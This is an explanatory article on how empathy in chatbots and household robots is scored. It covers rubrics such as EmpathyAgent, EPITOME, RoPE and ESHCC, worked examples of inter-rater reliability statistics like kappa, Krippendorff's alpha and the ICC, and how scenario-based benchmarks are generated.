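# Measuring empathy in conversational robots and agents

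## What is measured when a machine is scored for empathy, and what counts as reliable?

Artificial empathy is the branch of AI and robotics that deals with machines able to recognise a person's emotions and respond with apparent understanding and care. These machines include chat programs, companion robots for older people and robots that do housework. Researchers often compare versions of a machine by having a rater, who may be a person or a language model, read or watch its responses and score them, often on several aspects of empathy. EmpathyAgent, a benchmark (a standard set of test cases) for household robots that Chen and colleagues published in March 2025, uses eight such scores. How useful a score is depends on what the rater was judging and whether another rater would have given the same score.

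In an invented example, a woman comes home from the hospital, sits down on the stairs in her coat and tells her household robot that her father did not recognise her today. The robot stops loading the dishwasher, comes over and says, "That must have hurt. Shall I sit with you, or would you like some quiet?" She asks for quiet, so the robot dims the hall light and leaves the dishwasher off.

Someone who asks whether the robot was empathic may be asking whether anything inside it resembled concern, whether it behaved empathically by stopping what it was doing, naming a feeling and offering a choice, or whether the woman felt understood. The answers can differ. A robot with no inner life could do all of these things, and the woman might find it comforting, or she might find sympathy from a machine faintly insulting. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (Schaich Borg and Read, 2024) describes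 researchers who dismiss empathic machines with some version of "that's not real empathy". People who say this are usually talking about the robot's inner state, while the engineers they are answering are usually talking about its behaviour or about the user.

### Empathy felt, expressed and perceived

Psychologists commonly divide empathy into affective and cognitive forms. Affective (or emotional) empathy is an emotional reaction to what another person is going through, from catching their distress to feeling concern for them. Cognitive empathy is working out what the other person thinks, feels or wants. Lahnala, Welch and colleagues (2022), in *A Critical Reflection and Forward Perspective on Empathy and Natural Language Processing*, describe the affective processes as largely automatic and the cognitive ones as deliberate, and note that the two interact. Clinical evidence supports the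 division. Schaich Borg and Read point out that some people have trouble understanding what others know or believe but still respond with appropriate emotion, and some show the reverse. Many accounts also distinguish a motivated form, the wish for the other person to be better off, since a person can understand and even share someone's pain without wanting to help.

Whether a machine could have empathy depends on the definition. One philosophical account that Schaich Borg and Read quote requires the empathiser to be consciously aware of the other person's state and of what being in that state feels like. On that account, no test of outward behaviour could settle whether the robot on the stairs was empathic. Some neuroscientists, by contrast, count unconscious mimicry as empathy, and a tradition in medicine holds that "the sole judge of empathy is the receiver". Schaich Borg and Read don't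 choose between these definitions. They argue that different machines need different abilities. A program that answers medical questions online has to keep patients receptive to the answers. An assistant for frail or disabled people has to show sensitivity to one user's particular needs and vulnerabilities. The makers of a therapy machine want the patient to feel truly cared for, which is much harder to achieve.

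For measurement, the more important distinction is between trait, expressed and perceived empathy. Trait empathy is a person's general disposition to empathise, which psychologists mostly estimate with questionnaires. Expressed empathy is what someone says or does that conveys understanding of and care for another's feelings, regardless of what they feel themselves. Perceived empathy is how empathic someone seems to the person they are interacting with.

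In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) found that people's scores on empathy questionnaires and their views of their own performance were poor guides to the empathy they expressed. The team had 968 American volunteers each hold three text conversations in which they tried to comfort a language model playing someone in trouble, such as a person who had just lost a job or whose relative had cancer. Other language models then rated the volunteers' messages. Scores on two trait-empathy questionnaires explained at most 0.4% of the variation in expressed empathy. After a conversation, 87% of volunteers reported having shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", but the models rated them as having shown it effectively only 9% of the time.

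The better reading of the missing correlation is Kumar and colleagues' explanation that many people feel empathy but do not manage to put it into words. The model raters may have been harsh, but harshness alone would not remove a correlation, since a rater who marks everyone down equally leaves the order of the volunteers unchanged. Random noise in the scores could remove one, but the scores rose by about one standard deviation after a language model coached the volunteers, so they were not purely random.

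Measurements of a machine's empathy do not capture feeling at all. Yalçın (2019), in *Evaluating Empathy in Artificial Agents*, observed that the standard human methods rely on either self-reports or bodily signals such as heart rate and skin conductance, and that neither carries over to an artificial agent. The point about self-reports is now less clear, because language models can fill in a questionnaire. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Yu and colleagues in which GPT-4's answers to standard psychological instruments showed the same cognitive and affective structure as human answers, but at a lower overall level. Those answers are still text generated by the model, however. Since the questionnaires predicted so little about the volunteers' behaviour, there is no good reason to expect a model's questionnaire to predict how it will treat someone who is upset.

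Expressed and perceived empathy also need to be measured separately. Experiments reviewed by Kumar and colleagues found that a message makes people feel less heard once they learn that an AI wrote it. Perceived empathy falls even though the words, and so the expressed empathy, stay the same.

### Turning a concept into scores

Researchers cannot score empathy directly, so they must first operationalise it by deciding which observable things count as empathy and how to turn them into numbers. They choose dimensions (aspects scored separately), write a rubric setting out what raters should look for and which score to give, fix a scale, and decide whether and how to combine the results.

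Kumar and colleagues chose six dimensions. Three are things a supporter should do: encourage the other person to say more, validate their emotions and demonstrate understanding. Three are things to avoid, namely unsolicited advice, turning the conversation to oneself and dismissing the other's emotions. A rater gives each a score from 1 to 5, and the overall score is the sum of the desirable three minus the sum of the undesirable three:

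$$\text{overall} = (e + v + u) - (a + s + d)$$

It can run from −12 to 12. Before any coaching the volunteers covered nearly all of that range, from −11 to 12.

Choices like these reflect a theory of what good support is. Under the Kumar scheme, the robot on the stairs should gain points for validation for saying "That must have hurt". It then loses points for offering quiet, which did little to encourage the woman to say more, even though quiet was what she wanted. EPITOME, a 2020 framework by Sharma and colleagues that *Agentic Large Language Models* summarises, instead scores emotional reactions (warmth and concern), interpretations (signs of having understood) and explorations (questions that invite more). It doesn't penalise advice, so if the robot had also advised her to ring the ward in the morning, its score would have dropped under the Kumar scheme but stayed the same under EPITOME.

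Many papers on empathy in language technology do not define it clearly. Lahnala and colleagues examined 48 and found that 8 neither defined nor described empathy, 10 left readers to infer its meaning from the task, and 10 described it vaguely or conflated it with related concepts. Nineteen papers used a single rating that covered only emotional empathy, while 8 used several items to rate both emotional and cognitive empathy. Even papers that began with a careful definition covering several aspects of empathy often asked raters only one question, about emotional tone.

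### Who does the judging

In research on people, an empathy score can come from the person being assessed, the person they were talking to, or someone watching. People rate themselves on the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, a widely used questionnaire with 28 items. Patients fill in the CARE questionnaire after a consultation, rating the doctor from "poor" to "excellent" on ten points such as "Fully understanding your concerns". Observers score a live interaction, a recording or a transcript.

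A machine's self-report is of little use for measuring its empathy, so either the user or an observer must score it. Researchers have adapted human questionnaires for users by rewriting items about oneself as items about the robot. Yalçın describes two such adaptations and warns that no one had validated either. Observer ratings are easier to collect, because observers can score thousands of transcripts without requiring upset users to interact with a robot. Observers may be experts trained in communication or psychology, untrained crowd workers recruited online, or language models.

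The literature does not consistently distinguish empathy perceived by a conversation partner from empathy perceived by an observer. Yalçın uses "perceived empathy" for both. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) also uses the term for observers' ratings. In that study, independent raters read replies to 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. They gave an average of 3.71 to replies by people with a background in psychology and between 4.14 and 4.20 to replies by three language models. These ratings are evidence about what the text expressed, but they don't show whether the people who wrote the posts felt understood.

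User ratings and observer ratings have different weaknesses. Users have direct access to their own mental states, which an empathic agent is supposed to grasp. Lahnala and colleagues argue that, for mental states in general, a first-person account is more accurate than a third party's guess from words and circumstances. An observer reading the transcript cannot tell whether the woman on the stairs asked for quiet because she wanted it or because she had given up on being understood. But users' ratings can be affected by features unrelated to empathy. Yalçın's list of these includes the robot's looks and how smoothly it moves, neither of which is visible to a rater who has only a transcript.

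### Agreeing perfectly on the wrong thing

Reliability is the extent to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated. Between raters, it means that different people or models give the same score to the same response. Validity is whether the score measures what it is meant to measure.

Suppose a rubric for "emotional communication" awards one point for each expression of sympathy, up to five. Two raters apply it to a hundred transcripts and agree on every score, because counting is easy. A robot that expresses sympathy once gets one point, while a robot that says "I'm sorry, how awful, I'm so sorry, poor you, that's terrible" gets five. The reliability is perfect, but the rubric only measures the number of stock phrases.

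Real benchmarks have failed in a similar way. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an audit of ten popular tests for AI agents, in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks in one test. More raters would not have helped there because, as Caban argues, raters who agree on a distorted signal are agreeing on the distortion.

Evidence for validity has to come from something other than agreement between raters, and Caban sorts it into types that apply easily to empathy. Content evidence concerns whether the rubric covers what it is meant to measure. A rubric that covers only words leaves out actions such as dimming a light. Criterion evidence shows that the score matches an outside standard, such as users later reporting that they felt understood. The score should also correlate with other measures of empathy and be largely unrelated to things it is not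 meant to capture, such as the length of the reply.

Reliability comes first in practice, because scores that are mostly noise cannot measure anything. Evidence of it is often missing. Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no measure of agreement that corrects for chance. Caban picked the papers to illustrate known problems, so the proportion is not an estimate for the whole field.

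### Measures of agreement

The obvious measure is the percentage of responses on which two raters give the same score. Its weakness is that raters agree some of the time by luck, and very often if both favour the same score. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed share of agreements, and $P_e$ is the share expected if each rater used each score as often as they actually did, but assigned the scores at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

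Plain kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as just as bad as a 1 against a 5, which makes no sense for a rating scale. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. In the quadratic version the penalty grows with the square of the gap, so a three-point disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-point disagreement:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{(K-1)^2}$$

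$K$ is the number of points on the scale. $O_{ij}$ is the share of responses that the first rater scored $i$ and the second scored $j$. $E_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance, which is the share of all responses the first rater scored $i$ times the share the second scored $j$.

Weighted kappa compares two fixed raters who have both scored everything. Krippendorff's alpha has no such limits. It allows any number of raters and tolerates gaps in the data, which suits crowd work, where each person scores a handful of items:

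$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement among scores for the same response. $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance, calculated by pairing all the scores in the pool regardless of which response they belong to. For a scale with equal steps, disagreement is the squared difference between two scores, but other definitions are possible and the choice changes alpha. In *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, Krippendorff (2011) works through an example with four observers, twelve items and seven missing scores. Alpha is 0.743 if the values are treated as labels, 0.815 if they are treated as ranks and 0.849 if they are treated as equal steps.

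The intraclass correlation, or ICC, starts from a different idea. *Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability* derives it from classical test theory, in which each observed score is a true score plus random error. Reliability is then the share of the variance that belongs to the true scores:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{true}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{true}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

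True scores are invisible, so researchers estimate the shares from the ratings by analysis of variance. With $n$ responses and $k$ raters who have each scored all of them, let $MS_R$ be the mean square for responses (how much responses differ from one another), $MS_C$ the mean square for raters (how much some raters are kinder overall) and $MS_E$ the mean square for whatever remains. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, list ten forms of the ICC. For this kind of design they come down to four formulas:

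| | Consistency | Absolute agreement |
|---|---|---|
| One rater's score | $\dfrac{MS_R - MS_E}{MS_R + (k-1)MS_E}$ | $\dfrac{MS_R - MS_E}{MS_R + (k-1)MS_E + \frac{k}{n}(MS_C - MS_E)}$ |
| Mean of $k$ raters | $\dfrac{MS_R - MS_E}{MS_R}$ | $\dfrac{MS_R - MS_E}{MS_R + \frac{1}{n}(MS_C - MS_E)}$ |

If one rater's scores always equal another's plus a constant, the two raters agree perfectly under the consistency definition, but the constant counts as error under absolute agreement. Papers often write the absolute-agreement forms as ICC(2,1) for one rater and ICC(2,k) for the average of k raters, and both treat the raters as a sample from a larger pool. The corresponding consistency forms, ICC(3,1) and ICC(3,k), apply only to the particular raters in the study.

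The difference between the rows of that table is easy to overlook but can be very large, because averaging over raters cancels out errors. In *k-Rater Reliability* (2022), people judged how similar pairs of words are. A single judgement had a reliability of 0.590, and the mean of thirteen judgements had a reliability of 0.950. Both figures are correct, and which one matters depends on whether the published score comes from one rater or thirteen. *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.443 and an ICC(3,k) of 0.888 for the same reviewers. Most readers would call the first weak and the second excellent. Alpha describes individual scores and treats it as disagreement when one reviewer is more generous than the others. ICC(3,k) describes the average score and ignores that difference in generosity.

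Some studies that use questionnaires also report Cronbach's alpha, which is a different statistic from Krippendorff's alpha. It measures how closely the answers to a set of items meant to measure the same thing vary together. If ten questions about a robot's warmth have a high alpha, people who agree with one tend to agree with the rest.

### A rater who is always two points kinder

The invented ratings below show how far these statistics can diverge. Two raters score five robot responses for empathy on a scale from 1 to 7.

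| Response (invented ratings) | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 7 |

The raters put the responses in the same order but never give the same score. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation between their scores is still 1. For this reason, James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, advises reading correlations as association and not as reliability in the strict sense.

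For the ICC, the mean squares are $MS_R = 5$, $MS_C = 10$ and $MS_E = 0$. Both consistency forms equal $5/5 = 1$. For absolute agreement, the reliability is $5/(5 + \tfrac{2}{5}\cdot 10) = 0.56$ for one rater's score and $5/(5 + \tfrac{1}{5}\cdot 10) = 0.71$ for the mean of the two raters' scores.

For quadratically weighted kappa, every observed squared gap is 4. The chance level is the average squared gap between scores drawn at random from each rater's column, which is 8. (The $(K-1)^2$ in the weights cancels.) Kappa is therefore $1 - 4/8 = 0.50$. Krippendorff's alpha uses the same observed disagreement of 4 but calculates its chance level from all ten scores in one pool, where the average squared gap between two scores is 6.67. Alpha is therefore lower, at $1 - 4/6.67 = 0.40$.

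| Statistic | Value for the invented ratings |
|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 1.00 |
| ICC, consistency (one rater or mean of two) | 1.00 |
| ICC, absolute agreement, mean of two | 0.71 |
| ICC, absolute agreement, one rater | 0.56 |
| Quadratically weighted kappa | 0.50 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (equal steps) | 0.40 |

All of these numbers are correct, but they suit different purposes. If the purpose is to rank five robots, the raters are interchangeable and 1.00 is the relevant figure. If a robot needs a 5 to go on sale, Rater A passes one robot and Rater B passes three, so the lower figures matter. A paper that validates a model rater by its correlation with human scores therefore shouldn't treat the model's raw averages as meaningful, because correlation doesn't show whether the model and the humans score at the same level.

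### When nearly every score is near the top

A second distortion has the opposite effect and makes raters who almost always agree look very unreliable. In the next table, which also uses invented data, two raters score two sets of twenty responses from 1 to 5. In each set, they agree exactly on eighteen responses and differ by one point on the other two.

| Scores (invented ratings) | Responses in the varied set | Responses in the top-heavy set |
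|---|---|---|
| Both raters give 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Both give 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Both give 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Both give 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Both give 5 | 3 | 18 |
| A gives 4, B gives 5 | 1 | 1 |
| A gives 5, B gives 4 | 1 | 1 |
| **Exact agreement** | 90% | 90% |
| **Quadratically weighted kappa** | 0.975 | −0.05 |

The observed squared gap averages 0.1 in both sets. In the varied set, chance would produce an average of 4, so kappa is $1 - 0.1/4 = 0.975$. In the top-heavy set, each rater gives a 5 to nineteen of the twenty responses. Two people who did that at random would agree 90.5% of the time, so the squared gap expected by chance is only 0.095 and kappa is $1 - 0.1/0.095 = -0.05$. Krippendorff's alpha and the ICC also fall just below zero.

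Kappa can be low even when raters usually agree, a problem statisticians call the kappa paradox. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of software that extracts legal reasoning from court judgments, reports a weighted kappa of −0.11 for one rating scale on which the raters gave identical scores 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), kappa was 0.000 on some tasks where one annotator chose the same label every time, because observed agreement then equals the agreement expected by chance.

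When one score dominates, kappa can be near zero even if the raters largely agree. The scores then hold almost no information about which responses are better, which is a real defect in a benchmark. Koo and Li make the same point about the ICC, which can be low because the items hardly differ, and they suggest using at least thirty varied items and three raters. James mentions Gwet's AC1 and AC2, which estimate chance agreement differently and are steadier when one score dominates. It also helps to publish the exact agreement and the spread of scores alongside kappa.

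Adding some bad responses to the test set will raise kappa, but raters who can reliably tell a cruel reply from a kind one may still be unable to tell two kind replies apart. When all the agents being compared are fluent and polite, telling kind replies apart is the harder and more useful task.

The minimum acceptable coefficient is partly a matter of convention, and the conventions conflict. An ICC of 0.70 is "good" under the guidelines followed in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) but "moderate" under Koo and Li's. For Krippendorff's alpha, the same study treats anything below 0.67 as too weak to support conclusions. Caban keeps 0.67 for exploratory work, proposes 0.70 for scoring safety and bias, and asks for 0.80 where a score decides whether a system goes into use. Koo and Li add that the label should depend on the confidence interval, not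 the single estimate. In their example, an ICC of 0.932 with an interval from 0.879 to 0.965 counts as "good" to "excellent".

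## Where do the scored dimensions come from?

EmpathyAgent's dimensions have two main sources. One is a theory of how empathy works in humans and other mammals, which Yalçın turned into a list of abilities to test in machines. The other is RoPE (Robot's Perceived Empathy), a questionnaire for people who have interacted with a robot. Several of the dimensions mean something different in the benchmark than they did in these sources.

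### A theory about mammals

In 2002 Stephanie Preston and Frans de Waal proposed that empathy grows out of a simple mechanism in which perceiving another's emotional state activates the observer's own representation of that state, along with some of the associated bodily reactions. De Waal later compared empathy to a Russian doll, with each layer depending on the ones inside it. The innermost layer is matching the other's state, as when one baby's crying makes other babies cry. The next is concern for the other, which leads to consolation. The outermost is taking the other's perspective, which makes it possible to give help that fits the other's situation.

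Yalçın contrasts this with the older habit of treating affective and cognitive empathy as separate. In the layered account they are connected, and both rest on more basic processes: recognising and expressing emotions, regulating one's own emotions, appraising situations and attributing mental states to others. A neighbour who found the woman on the stairs would notice her posture and feel some of her distress, but would also have to keep that distress in check and work out that she was hurt because her father had failed to recognise her. These processes vary with circumstances. Strong emotions are easier to recognise than faint ones, and how people regulate their response depends on their mood, their personality and how well they know the other person.

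The claim that the outer layers depend on the inner ones is about evolved brains, and it may not hold for machines. A language model can write a consoling sentence without first catching anyone's distress. So the theory is a reasonable source of things to test, but it gives little reason to expect a machine that does badly on an inner layer to do badly on the outer ones too.

### Testing the whole and testing the parts

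Yalçın proposed two kinds of evaluation for artificial agents. One is system-level evaluation, in which people interact with the complete agent, or watch someone else do so, and judge how empathic it was overall. These judgements can be affected by the agent's looks and movement, and by the user's personality, culture and experience with computers. The agent's role can also affect them, since people expect a companion to be friendlier than a trainer.

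Feature-level evaluation tests each component separately. Suppose the household robot mistakes the woman's flat voice for calm. Its later steps may all work properly, but because they rely on that mistake, it cheerfully offers to put some music on. A system-level score would be low without showing why, while a separate test of emotion recognition would locate the fault.

Yalçın grouped the features to test under three mechanisms:

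- Emotional communication is the ability to recognise and express emotions. It needs testing in every channel the agent uses, so text is enough for a chat program, but an embodied agent also needs tests of its speech, gestures and face.
- Emotion regulation is the control of emotional responses, which may depend on personality and mood.
- Cognitive processes include appraisal (judging what a situation means for someone) and imagining the situation from the other person's side.

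Engineers already had standard tests of emotion recognition. Psychologists had questionnaires for emotion regulation, but nobody working on artificial empathy had used them. The only tests of the cognitive processes were designed for humans, such as putting pictures in order to tell a social story or spotting the remark in a short story that would upset someone. Yalçın offered the framework as a checklist and expected different agents to need different parts of it.

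Chen, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *EmpathyAgent*, cite Yalçın as the basis for two of their dimensions, emotional communication and emotion regulation. They kept the feature names but not Yalçın's method of testing. Yalçın wanted engineers to test an emotion recogniser by itself, whereas in EmpathyAgent a model scores the robot's output for emotional communication. If the robot's reply is bland, that score doesn't show whether the robot missed the emotion or recognised it but didn't express it. Chen and colleagues partly address this by scoring the robot's description of the situation separately from its plan and its actions.

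The meaning of emotion regulation changed more. In Yalçın's work, the agent adjusts its own emotional response, but Chen and colleagues instruct the rater to assess whether the robot improves the character's mood.

### The RoPE questionnaire

Charrier and colleagues published RoPE in a two-page paper in 2019. Users rate how much they agree with statements about the robot. Hitos-García, Gutiérrez-Vela and colleagues (2026) compare instruments for measuring perceived empathy in *Empatía Percibida en Interacciones Humano-Agente*. They explain that Charrier's team adapted measures of human empathy and avoided wording that assumes abilities robots lack.

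RoPE has two subscales. Empathic understanding is the ability to become aware of and understand another person's experiences and feelings. Its items include "The robot knows me and my needs" and the reverse-scored "The robot does not understand me". Empathic response is how someone communicates their attempt to understand. Its items include "The robot comforts me when I am upset" and "The robot encourages me".

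The items do not follow these definitions closely. "The robot helps me when I need it" belongs to the response subscale, although a robot can help with a heavy box without communicating any understanding. The understanding subscale includes an item about whether the robot seems to feel bad when the user is sad, which is an emotional reaction. The subscales therefore don't match the division between cognitive and affective empathy, so a researcher cannot tell from the two scores which kind a robot lacks.

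Sources disagree about how many items the RoPE scale has. The HRI Scale Database's *Robotic perceived empathy (RoPE scale)*, an entry in George Mason University's catalogue of questionnaires about robots, lists 16, eight for each subscale. *Artificial Empathy Classification* (2023), a survey of the field, gives 18, and Hitos-García and colleagues give 18 plus four extra. Sixteen is the best-supported count of scored items, because Chen and colleagues also number the items from 1 to 8 in each subscale. They number the fillers, which are statements mixed into a questionnaire that do not count towards the score, separately. The survey's 18 may include two fillers, since the survey lists fillers as part of the scale. Hitos-García and colleagues' count of 18 plus four fits neither list.

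### How well tested is RoPE?

RoPE passes 5 of the 13 quality checks in the HRI Scale Database. Charrier and colleagues defined what they meant to measure, wrote items that the database's reviewers judged to fit that definition, explained how they generated and removed items, and published the final list. The reviewers found no report of a factor analysis, a reliability coefficient or a test of validity. Factor analysis shows which items rise and fall together across respondents, and without it there is no evidence that RoPE's two subscales measure different things.

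A low rating of this kind shows that evidence is missing, not that the questionnaire is bad. A two-page paper has little room for statistics, and the reviewers note that an earlier paper covers the development of the items. According to Hitos-García and colleagues, experts in cognitive science and robotics did a preliminary check. Charrier's team also planned to test the French version with recordings of Cozmo, a small robot, reacting either empathically or neutrally.

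Later studies have supplied some of the missing evidence. Hitos-García and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Daher and colleagues in which RoPE scores differed between more and less empathic versions of a medical chatbot's replies. That is evidence of validity, though Daher's team recommended larger samples and other settings. *Designing Empathetic Companions* (2025) studied how people perceive the personality of a robot called Navel. Cronbach's alpha was above 0.7 for every questionnaire in the study. Of the three personality traits examined, only agreeableness affected the two empathy scores, which are labeled EU and ER, as in RoPE's subscales.

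A high alpha does not show that understanding and response are separate, and neither does the effect of agreeableness, because it appeared in both scores. In 2024 Schmidmaier, Rupp and colleagues still saw no reliable and validated instrument for measuring the perceived empathy of interactive systems, so they developed a questionnaire called PETS.

### From a user's answers to a model's scores

Chen and colleagues published a list matching seven of their eight dimensions to RoPE items. The table below lists shortened versions of the items, along with the other sources they cite for each dimension. An R marks a reverse-scored item, where agreement lowers the robot's score.

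| EmpathyAgent dimension | Other basis cited | Matching RoPE items, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Action and dialogue association | Cognitive process of empathy (Park and Whang, 2022) | Does not understand me (R); usually understands all of what I mean |
| Individual understanding | Perspective-taking (Park and Whang, 2022) | Knows me and my needs; perceives and accepts my characteristics |
| Emotional communication | Yalçın | Appreciates how my experiences feel to me; cares about my feelings; reacts to my words but misses my feelings (R); seems to feel bad when I am sad |
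| Emotion regulation | Yalçın | Comforts me; encourages me; praises me when I have done well |
| Helpfulness | None | Helps me when I need it |
| Adaptability | A 2018 pilot study by Charrier and colleagues | Acts no differently whether what I express is "good" or "bad" (R); acts the same whatever I tell it about myself (R); responds too automatically for me to get through (R) |
| Coherence | None | Knows what it is doing (filler) |
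| Legality | None | None |

Legality means that the simulated robot can carry out the actions it proposes. This is checked by a script and has little to do with empathy. The other seven dimensions depend on a rater's judgement, and some are better supported than others: emotional communication is supported by four items and a theory, helpfulness by a single item.

Coherence has the weakest link to RoPE. The only related item is "The robot knows what it is doing", a filler that Charrier and colleagues did not count as a sign of empathy. Agreement with it is mostly a judgement of competence. A robot that finished loading the dishwasher while the woman cried would still seem to know what it was doing. In the rubric, coherence is mainly about whether the robot's words and actions are consistent with each other. This is a sensible requirement for a household robot, but RoPE provides no grounds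 for calling it part of empathy.

The list leaves out one scored item, "The robot knows when I want to talk and lets me do so." Chen and colleagues do not explain the omission, but it is probably because the robot in EmpathyAgent responds to a written scenario only once, so the character never gets to continue the conversation or decline to. The omission matters because this item comes closest to describing what the robot on the stairs did well when it offered the woman a choice between company and quiet. A robot that talked over her could lose points under other dimensions, but none of the eight specifically covers whether it gives her room to talk.

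EmpathyAgent changes who answers RoPE's items, which matters more than any single item. In RoPE, users rate a robot they have dealt with themselves. In EmpathyAgent, the person in need is a fictional character, and GPT-4-turbo scores the robot as an outside observer. Chen and colleagues therefore reworded the items. For example, "The robot cares about my feelings" became an instruction to assess whether the robot cares about the character's feelings. This turns a measure of perceived empathy into a judgement of expressed empathy. Even a thorough validation of RoPE would not validate EmpathyAgent's scores, because it would show that users' answers to these statements are meaningful, but not whether a model's answers on behalf of a fictional character are.

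### When treating people the same counts against the robot

All three adaptability items are complaints that a robot does not change its behaviour. One of them almost certainly descends from the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, which the psychologist Godfrey Barrett-Lennard published in 1962 so that clients could rate their therapists. The inventory is rooted in Carl Rogers's person-centred therapy, which holds that clients improve when the therapist provides certain conditions. *Tackling the Scaffolding Paradox* (2026), a study of a robot that coaches people for job interviews, used a 12-item version covering three of these conditions: empathic understanding, congruence (being genuine) and unconditional positive regard (accepting the client whatever the client reveals).

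Barrett-Lennard's full inventory includes a statement that the therapist feels the same towards the client whether the client's thoughts and feelings are "good" or "bad". Agreement counts in the therapist's favour, as a sign of unconditional regard. RoPE has nearly the same statement about a robot, but agreement counts against the robot.

A small change of wording explains most of the reversal. The inventory concerns the therapist's *feeling* towards the client, while the RoPE item concerns the robot's *actions* towards the user. Charrier and colleagues may have made the change because robots have no feelings, which would fit their policy of avoiding abilities that robots lack. But a robot that acts the same way whatever the user says has not listened, whereas a good therapist can feel just as warmly towards a client after a shameful confession as after news of a promotion, and still respond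 differently to each.

The reversal is therefore defensible, but it leaves the item ambiguous. Suppose the woman tells her robot that she lost her temper with her father at the hospital, and it treats her as kindly as before. She might agree, as praise, that "good" or "bad" feelings make no difference to how it acts, but her answer would lower its score. A factor analysis might reveal the problem, since the item would fit poorly with the others in its subscale.

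Chen and colleagues kept the ambiguity in their rubric, which lists this indifference to "good" and "bad" among the situations a robot should avoid. Under their rubric for individual understanding, raters must assess whether the robot accepts the character's individual characteristics. The two instructions are compatible if acceptance is an attitude and adaptability means choosing fitting actions. The rubric does not state this distinction, so a model rater that reads it literally could mark a robot down for being non-judgemental.

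By contrast, the researchers in the interview-coach study replaced "therapist" with "robot" and kept the original scoring, so the robot earned points for unconditional regard. A robot that was equally accepting whatever people told it could score well on that questionnaire and badly on RoPE's adaptability items.

### What other schemes leave in and out

Sharma and colleagues developed EPITOME for messages between people on online mental health forums. It scores each message 0 (absent), 1 (weak) or 2 (strong) on three dimensions: emotional reactions, interpretations and explorations. For interpretations, "I understand how you feel" scores 1 because it names no feeling, and "This must be terrifying" scores 2.

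The Empathy Scale for Human–Computer Communication (ESHCC) has ten items, each scored from 1 to 7, for rating a whole conversation with a dialogue system. Its designers adapted it from a scale for observers of psychotherapy and removed references to gesture and tone of voice, since most dialogue systems communicate only in words. They chose outside observers over users because any number of observers can rate the same transcript, while each user rates a different conversation, since the same prompt rarely produces the same reply twice. They proposed the scale before carrying out a validation study.

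The table gives a rough comparison of the three schemes.

| What earns a score | EmpathyAgent | EPITOME | ESHCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the person's feelings | Emotional communication | Interpretations | Understanding feelings; attunement to the inner world |
| Understanding what the person means | Action and dialogue association | Interpretations | Understanding the cognitive framework |
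| Showing warmth or concern | Emotional communication | Emotional reactions | Concern; warmth; resonating with feelings |
| Inviting the person to say more | Not scored | Explorations | Part of the two understanding items |
| Adjusting to the person | Adaptability; individual understanding | Not scored | Responsiveness; expressiveness |
| Accepting without judging | Part of individual understanding | Not scored | Acceptance of feelings |
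| Improving the person's mood | Emotion regulation | Not scored | Not scored |
| Giving practical help | Helpfulness | Not scored | Not scored |
| Consistency or credibility | Coherence | Not scored | Fallacy avoidance |

All three schemes cover understanding and warmth, so those dimensions have the strongest case for inclusion in any measure of empathy. The differences mostly follow from the kind of agent or text each scheme was designed to assess. A household robot can fetch things, so its scheme includes practical help, whereas a forum message can only ask, comfort or interpret. But EmpathyAgent's robot can speak as well as act, so embodiment doesn't explain why its scheme has no separate score for questions that invite the person to say more.

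The ESHCC also handles acceptance better than RoPE does. It has one item for accepting the person's feelings without judgement and another for adjusting replies to what the person says, and both count in the system's favour. A rater can score both highly without deciding whether steadiness is good or bad.

EPITOME and the ESHCC can score the same sentence in opposite ways. Under EPITOME, a supporter can earn the top score for interpretation by describing a similar experience, which makes sense when the supporter is a person who has had one. Under fallacy avoidance, the ESHCC penalises a machine for implausible claims about its own life, such as saying that camomile tea helps it sleep. If the robot on the stairs had told the woman, "My father stopped recognising me too, and I felt invisible," it could have earned full marks for interpretation under EPITOME and lost marks under the ESHCC.

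## How do tests with written scenarios and characters work?

Many researchers test empathy by inventing a character with a problem and scoring how the robot or agent responds. Waiting for real people to get upset near a robot would be slow, and each person would be upset about something different. In EmpathyAgent, the character moves around a simulated home, says a sentence or two and gets one response. In some newer tests, a language model plays the character and the conversation continues after the first response.

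### Building 10,000 scenarios

Chen and colleagues set their scenarios in VirtualHome, a simulated home in which figures can walk around, pick things up and switch on appliances. They paired each of 100 characters with each of 20 short films of a person moving around the home. GPT-4-turbo, an OpenAI model, wrote five scenarios for each pair. This gave 10,000 samples, 9,000 for training models and 1,000 for testing them.

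A language model also invented the characters. It had to give each one two distinctive personality traits, a profession, hobbies, social relationships and some life experiences. To vary the characters, Chen and colleagues included in each request a different conversation from EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of human conversations that show empathy. GPT-4-turbo then received a character and the list of movements in a film. It wrote a scenario to explain the movements and a remark of up to 15 words for the character to say, as if talking to themselves.

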